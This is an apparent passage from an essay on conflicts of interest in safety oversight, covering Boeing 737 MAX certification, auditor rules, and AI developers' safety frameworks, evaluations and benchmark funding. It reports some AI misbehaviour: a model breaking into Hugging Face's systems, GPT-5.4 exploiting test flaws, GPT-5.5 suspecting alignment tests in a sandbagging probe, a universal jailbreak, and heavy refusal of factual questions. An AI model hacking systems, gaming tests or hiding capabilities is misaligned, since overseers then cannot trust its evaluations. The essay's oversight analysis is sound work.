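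The 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this system. Under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly even when the aircraft was flying at a safe angle.

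This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing employees had known of the danger for years. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

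In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it new could mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

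Some of these silences broke no rule. For example, Boeing had no legal duty to share the simulator result. The representatives also had reason to be careful, since 39% of respondents to a 2016 company survey said they perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They were in a much harder position than an outside auditor who can find another client.

The FAA's own employees were not reliably independent either. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

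Democratic staff wrote the committee's account, which Republicans on the committee called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The crashes also had other causes. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches would stop the nose-down movements, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. Still, the central findings come largely from Boeing's own emails and minutes, which are hard to dismiss as partisan.

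Congress reformed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers' employees still do certification work, but the FAA must now approve each one who acts on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical findings. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against these employees, but that retaliation was still possible through decisions about pay and layoffs.

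### Why auditors can't sell consulting to their clients

After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress tried to make financial auditors more independent by limiting what else they could sell their audit clients. Arthur Andersen had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. If it had refused to approve the company's accounts, it could have lost both. Consulting also creates a problem whatever the size of the fee, because a firm that designs a client's accounting system or values its assets will later have to audit its own work.

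The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of public companies from selling those clients bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial information systems and most other consulting. Auditors may still sell a client tax advice if the audit committee of its board approves, and they may sell consulting to companies they do not audit. The Act also created an oversight body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine those auditors.

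The reasoning is sound, but it is less clear that the ban made audits more accurate. Studies from around the time of the Act disagreed about whether auditors with large consulting fees did worse audits. The Act also still let clients pay their auditors. That matters because the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment favoured an imaginary client that had bought no consulting from them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

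Credit ratings provide some evidence that payment itself influences judgments. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The Gujarat package has the strongest evidence. Factories were randomly assigned, so the two groups are unlikely to have differed in some other way, and the researchers checked both the auditors' honesty and the pollution itself. There is much less evidence for using only one part of the package, as a proposal for AI audits might, or for applying it to tests that a second team cannot easily repeat.

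Trial registration comes next, especially when a regulator also sees the full results. The antidepressant studies clearly show that access to complete records exposes selective publication. They are weaker evidence that registration prevents it, because they compare drugs from different periods and much else changed in between.

The ban on consulting by auditors ranks lower. It removed an obvious temptation, but research on the effects of consulting fees is mixed, and clients still pay for their own audits.

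The aviation reforms have the least evidence that they work, although the House inquiry makes a detailed case that the old system had failed. Fatal crashes are too rare for a few years without one to show much, and there is no comparison group. Of these reforms, the duty to disclose has the clearest justification, because Boeing knew that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and the FAA was certifying the aircraft without that information.

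## Safety frameworks written by AI developers

Frontier developers write their own safety standards, called safety frameworks. Boeing's employees, by contrast, did much of the checking on the 737 MAX, but the US government wrote the standards they checked against. Twelve developers had published a framework when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some recent laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework, but leave most of its content to the company.

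### From threshold to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version OpenAI applied to Astra, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released and, for a Critical model, during development as well.

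Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with score cut-offs it chose in advance. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, to match what a determined attacker could do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The panel can ask for slower, more thorough work, such as laboratory studies. It weighs all the evidence, so a score above the cut-off does not by itself mean that the model has crossed the threshold.

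If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, match safeguards to each and report how well they work. The panel recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive or a deputy appoints the panel's members and makes the final decision, and can do so without the panel. The board can reverse the decision. For major releases, OpenAI then publishes its results and reasoning, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Changes to the framework go through the same panel and executive.

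Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follow a similar sequence. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, does much of the work. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the thresholds | Chief executive and scaling officer propose, board approves | Safety panel reviews, chief executive decides | Company sets them, unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review |
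| Evaluate the model | Company experts | Company staff, then safety panel | Company staff, with outside experts "as needed" |
| Judge the safeguards | Chief executive and scaling officer | Safety panel advises, chief executive decides | Unnamed "governance function" |
| Decide on release | Chief executive and scaling officer | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule | Unnamed "governance function" |
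| Publish | Company, which must disclose that it has made redactions | Company, which may redact or summarise | Company decides what to share |
| Revise the framework | Board, after consulting the trust | Safety panel advises, chief executive decides | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review |

No outside organisation can block a release at any of the three developers. Google DeepMind doesn't name the people who decide on releases, so a reader can't tell whether they are also responsible for sales.

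Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, the trust must approve them, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But a review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if Anthropic has both concluded that a model can automate AI research and heavily redacted its report.

All three companies can also take their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind may count the added risk of a release as low if similar models are already available with few protections. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on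 this argument. A model probably adds less danger when an equivalent is already available, but if every developer reasons this way, each can use the others' behaviour to justify its own.

### What happened when Astra reached the threshold

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

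Astra arrived before OpenAI had revised its framework. After its first warning in August 2026, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as a future step. It also reported a two-week pause in some training, but that pause followed a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later it declared Astra Critical, described the safeguards such a model needed and judged that Astra had them.

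OpenAI can argue that it kept to the rule, because Astra had only possibly reached the threshold in August and the safeguards were in place by the time the company was sure. The threshold also burdened OpenAI, since work stopped and the company estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. But a developer that can wait until its safeguards are ready before declaring a threshold crossed will never have to halt.

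### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The new version still has capability thresholds, but the strictest safeguards attached to them are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

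Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also says it might pause in other cases.

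Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. Experiments by Moore and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, because the agents they tested badly underestimated their own bias.

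The competition argument has some merit, since European CFC producers gained market share when the United States restricted aerosols by itself. But the argument would justify dropping almost any burdensome promise, and the company that benefits from dropping the promise also decides when competition has become too strong to keep it. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

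Gallagher calls the original policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made, and argues that it failed because it applied only to Anthropic. If so, the remedy would be minimum standards for every developer, much as the CFC treaty bound DuPont's European rivals as well as DuPont.

### Looser rules at OpenAI, tighter ones at Google DeepMind

OpenAI loosened its release rule in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, but would now release a "high risk" one with appropriate safeguards. The change was smaller than it sounds because the old limit already applied to a model's risk after safeguards. OpenAI had measured that risk by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, a method it now called flawed. It also stopped tracking the risk of mass persuasion under its Preparedness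 Framework and left it to its terms of service and other policies. An outside critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new structure was more sensible but "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

In April 2026, by contrast, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* added lower thresholds that require some precautions before a model becomes severely dangerous, and raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. It also kept a flexible rule for "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may soon reach a dangerous level. When a model reaches one, the company may respond by moving the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level is still distant.

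The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, saw more weakening than strengthening in developers' safety frameworks. Its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the highest of nine grades for safety frameworks was a B-minus, and two companies failed.

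### The Midas Project's findings

Gallagher's article is from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The article covers four developers. The clearest case is xAI, which published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. Auditors in Gujarat similarly reported many factories as just inside the pollution limit, but a single score like xAI's could easily be chance.

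The case against Google is weaker. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model, that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new safety evaluations for any material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. That inference is plausible but unproven. Google may well have done the extra tests, but outsiders couldn't check them.

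Gallagher also criticises Anthropic for writing a second, less detailed framework to satisfy California's law and leaving the original as a voluntary promise. OpenAI (2026) published a separate compliance document in May, but said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards against misuse before public release, and safeguards against misalignment, or a model overstepping its limits, before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

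Gallagher reports that OpenAI defended itself by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It said it had no robust way to test for this ability.

The framework offers some support for OpenAI's reading. Its description of the danger from a High cyber model mentions long-range autonomy as part of how such a model might escape the company's monitoring. But the list of required safeguards beside it does not make long-range autonomy a condition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

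The critics have the better argument. OpenAI's reading also has a practical problem, because a company that can't test whether a model has an ability can't skip a safeguard on the grounds that the model lacks it. None of this shows that OpenAI knowingly broke its rule, and it may have just drafted the passage badly. But OpenAI wrote the passage and decided what it meant, and no independent body could settle the question before the model went on sale.

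### GPT-5.5 and the unchecked repair

The criticism of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, was more about evidence than wording. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found it to be the most capable model yet on individual cyber tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had withheld its comparable model, Mythos, from the public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests.

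The institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around those safeguards across many requests. OpenAI fixed the problem and said outside testers working for it had confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test that version. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

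Hashim did not claim that the model was unsafe, and acknowledged that OpenAI had other protections, such as banning suspicious accounts. The release also did not break OpenAI's framework, under which outside tests of safeguards happen only if OpenAI thinks they are warranted and good testers are available. But a second test by the institute would have been more valuable than usual, because it had already found one serious weakness.

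### Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it added a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the first report, from February 2026. The worry is that AI that can do AI researchers' work could speed up progress so much that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready.

Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means that two years of normal progress happen in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and a doubled pace would produce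 an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

In its February report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR agreed with this but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research showing that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

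METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic planned to correct the report, and METR published a second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, based on the expected changes. METR still found the case inadequate. So METR was free to criticise Anthropic in public, but its judgement came too late to affect the release.

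In August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast.

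Anthropic also volunteered some unflattering facts in August, including that a gap in one of its automated filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It also lowered its earlier assessment of its protection against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would not have expected the company to reveal all of its mistakes.

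### Do developers move thresholds when they become inconvenient?

A developer might change a threshold because it would delay a profitable model or because it was poorly chosen. Some early thresholds clearly were. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. The company later decided that this ability, at the level first described, did not justify those safeguards. Commercial pressure also doesn't explain why Google DeepMind added lower thresholds, or why OpenAI declared Astra Critical when it could have redefined the term.

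The timing of some changes is more suspicious. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. Anthropic first applied the standard later that month. The company said it made the change because the main danger came from many people misusing a model, which did not require anyone to steal it.

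In July 2026, five weeks before its second Risk Report, Anthropic also clarified its threshold for automated research. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress but AI assistance brought it back to normal, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI had doubled the speed of research. The company reasoned that it wanted to detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach at a time when AI was visibly speeding up the company's work.

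Neither explanation quite fits the change in February 2026. Anthropic removed the duty to pause on reaching its thresholds and openly gave competition as the reason, without saying that the thresholds were in the wrong place. In other cases both explanations may be true, because a vague rule, like the one in the Codex dispute, is easier to bend under pressure.

Dated internal records would help show why a company changed a threshold. If it began the rewrite before it saw the relevant test results, pressure from those results can't have caused the change. Philip Morris's memos settled a similar question about what the company knew and when, but only after lawsuits forced their release. Anthropic's public list of changes gives the date of each revision, but not what the company knew about its unreleased models at the time.

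A less intrusive test would be to judge the same model under the old and new versions of a framework and publish both verdicts. If revisions regularly changed "stop" to "go" and almost never the reverse, bad drafting would not explain the pattern well. Experts who had not seen the model's results could also judge which version tracked the danger better.

Developers could remove much of the doubt by fixing the rules for each model before they start training it, as drug companies register a trial's main outcome before the trial begins. If a developer then loosened a threshold, the change would apply only to its next model. A badly chosen threshold might delay a release for no good reason, so the developer would need a way to make exceptions, preferably with the approval of someone who doesn't work there.

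## AI tests and safety products built, funded or bought by developers

The thresholds in a safety framework are only as good as the tests used to measure models against them, and the developer usually chooses both. Customers compare models on mathematics and coding, so a developer wants high scores on those tests. But it has reason to hope for low scores on tests of cyberattack or biological weapons capabilities, because a high score can delay a release or require expensive safeguards.

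### How a dangerous model can pass a test

Suppose a model can complete dangerous tasks 60% of the time. Its developer gives it 50 attempts and flags the model as dangerous if it succeeds 25 or more times. On average the model will succeed 30 times, but about 6% of the time it will succeed 24 times or fewer by chance, and the test will miss the danger.

Now suppose the developer runs the whole test five times and reports only the lowest result. One unlucky run is then enough to hide the danger. A single run raises the alarm with probability 0.9427, so the chance that at least one of five independent runs fails to is:

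1 − 0.9427⁵ ≈ 0.26

The developer would miss the danger about 26% of the time without publishing a single false number.

Poor elicitation can do more harm than selective reporting. If testers give the model clumsy tools and it succeeds only 50% of the time as a result, a single honestly reported run will miss the danger 44% of the time.

| What the developer does | Chance of missing the danger |
|---|---|
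| Reports one run of 50 attempts | 6% |
| Reports the lowest of five runs | 26% |
| Pools all five runs, with the alarm at 125 of 250 | Under 0.1% |
| Reports one run with poor tools | 44% |
| Pools five runs with poor tools | 47% |

A rule that made developers publish every run would solve only part of the problem, because more attempts reduce the effect of bad luck but don't make up for bad tools.

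Real tests can be at least this sensitive to the setup. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget on simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. Results also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so the model didn't lose track of it.

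Whoever runs a test also has to decide which successes count. METR measures how long a task an AI model can reliably complete, based on the time a human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR discounted those passes. METR was probably right to discount them, but a company would prefer the higher figure when advertising the model and the lower one when arguing that it was safe.

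Models can also recognise a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test. The result is reassuring, but less so than if the model had not suspected a test.

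OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to include at least one run through Codex, its own coding agent. The request is sensible because customers use Codex, and a cruder harness could make the model look weaker than it is. Evaluators are still free to try a stronger harness, and they should, because OpenAI supplies Codex and also has an interest in the results.

Developers have a lot of freedom in how they run even well-known public tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems. From its o3-mini model onwards, OpenAI reported results for 477 of them, while Anthropic eventually used all 500. Anthropic averaged 25 trials for Claude Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.7. These choices may have had ordinary technical reasons, and averaging several runs is much better than picking one. But readers compare the scores as if the companies had run the same test.

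### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by mathematicians Epoch recruited. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms under which OpenAI paid for the benchmark. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

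The contract also stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but got it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. It then disclosed the funding, but not OpenAI's ownership of the problems or access to the solutions. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the mathematicians had not been told of OpenAI's involvement. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email, so many assumed that no AI company would see the problems. Epoch explained OpenAI's ownership and access in the later statement, after the post appeared.

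Epoch shares the blame for the incomplete disclosure. Its contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it acknowledged that it had not done so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the organisation should have pushed harder for openness from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

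There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said the company had agreed not to, but the agreement was verbal, and outsiders could not check it. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using the problems to choose between model versions or settings.

The 50 held-back solutions provide a partial check, because a model that did much worse on those problems than on the rest would look suspicious. The check is not very sensitive, because if a model can solve about a quarter of the problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on those 50 and the other 250.

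In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't show that the earlier score was dishonest, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model with much more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But for four months the only published score for o3 came from OpenAI, which sold the model and owned the test.

Epoch promised that for later work, including a harder set of problems that OpenAI also commissioned, it would tell contributors about funding and access before they took part and disclose both publicly. Those terms address the secrecy, but OpenAI would still own problems used to compare its models with those of competitors, who cannot see the problems. However, Epoch had approached several possible funders before it settled on OpenAI, and the test might not have existed without the money.

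### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

A developer can also buy the company that makes the test. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find security weaknesses. A typical test checks whether an outsider can trick a company's AI assistant into leaking customer data. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that use AI agents as "coworkers".

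Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company had 23 staff, that more than 350,000 developers had used its software, and that 130,000 used it every month. Over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. The software's public page lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users, so OpenAI now owns a testing tool that a direct competitor has used.

OpenAI and Promptfoo both promised to keep Promptfoo's core software open source, meaning anyone can read, copy and change the code. Promptfoo's founders also promised to keep supporting models from many providers. The project's public page now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, and the code still has the permissive MIT licence.

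The licence offers more protection than the promises, because anyone could take the existing code and develop it independently if OpenAI neglected the tool or biased it towards its own models. According to Promptfoo, tests also run on the user's own machine, which should ease the worry that OpenAI could see competitors' results. But the licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to write new tests, which are needed as attackers find new methods. Neither announcement said how long the support for other companies' models would last.

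A conflict of interest arises when a business buys its AI agents from OpenAI and uses OpenAI's built-in test to find out whether they are secure. The United States bars auditors from designing their clients' financial systems, but no similar rule applies here. One practical argument for building the test in is that many customers would otherwise not test at all. OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide now refers developers to the open-source version of the test. A cautious customer could use that version and have someone else choose the attacks.

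### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, which is unusual for competitors. They ran the tests with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most simulated scenarios. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they made few false statements. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

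In the exchange, the company whose model was being tested did not choose the tests. A competitor has no reason to go easy on a rival's model, and may know testing techniques that the rival's staff have missed. But it has a reason to make the rival look bad, and it knows its own models better, so it may unintentionally get better performance from them. Both companies published some results that favoured the other, which suggests balance but does not prove it.

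Anthropic and OpenAI also both want the public and regulators to believe that AI companies can look after safety themselves, and each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models. Their rivalry therefore does not guarantee candour, although nothing suggests that they had an understanding like the cigarette companies' pact not to compete on safety. Their evaluations of each other's models could not have influenced the decision to release them, because the models were already on sale.

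Publishing the tests gives more people control over them. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds long simulated conversations with another and a third scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. It released a related tool, Bloom, that December. Anyone can run such tools on any company's models, read how the scoring works and change it.

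Publishing a test makes it harder for a developer to hide a weak setup or report only its best run, since others can repeat the test. It does less to address the developer's choice of what to look for. In Anthropic's first results from Petri, an open-source testing tool, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly tied with OpenAI's GPT-5 for the top position. That ranking may be accurate, but Anthropic had also chosen the scenarios and defined the bad behaviour. Publishing a test also has a drawback, because developers can then train their models to do well on it.

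### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that all developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

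A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, then over *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for doing them well.

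OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Their post gave no figure for the first limit and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

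Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Kaplan's main objection to a limit on loss is that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Kaplan also argued that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning,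 which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan's main point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the effect in models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, which is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

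Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one, the equivalent of ventilation holes in a cigarette filter. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance.

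It is hard to tell whose interests the proposal serves. Publishing the figures gave OpenAI's competitors useful information, and a strict limit could hurt OpenAI because its pretraining had recently begun to improve quickly again. But a limit just beyond OpenAI's best model would mostly hold back whoever was about to overtake it. The proposal gives no number, so nobody outside the companies can say which kind of limit it would be.

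Kaplan would also measure a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but applying them takes much more judgement. Anthropic has already had to clarify what counts as a doubling of research speed under its own policy. Perplexity is cruder but leaves less room for argument, once someone other than the developer has chosen the text and inspected the training. I doubt either company's preferred list would stay the same if an outside body had to enforce it.

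### Glasswing and the flaws nobody has fixed

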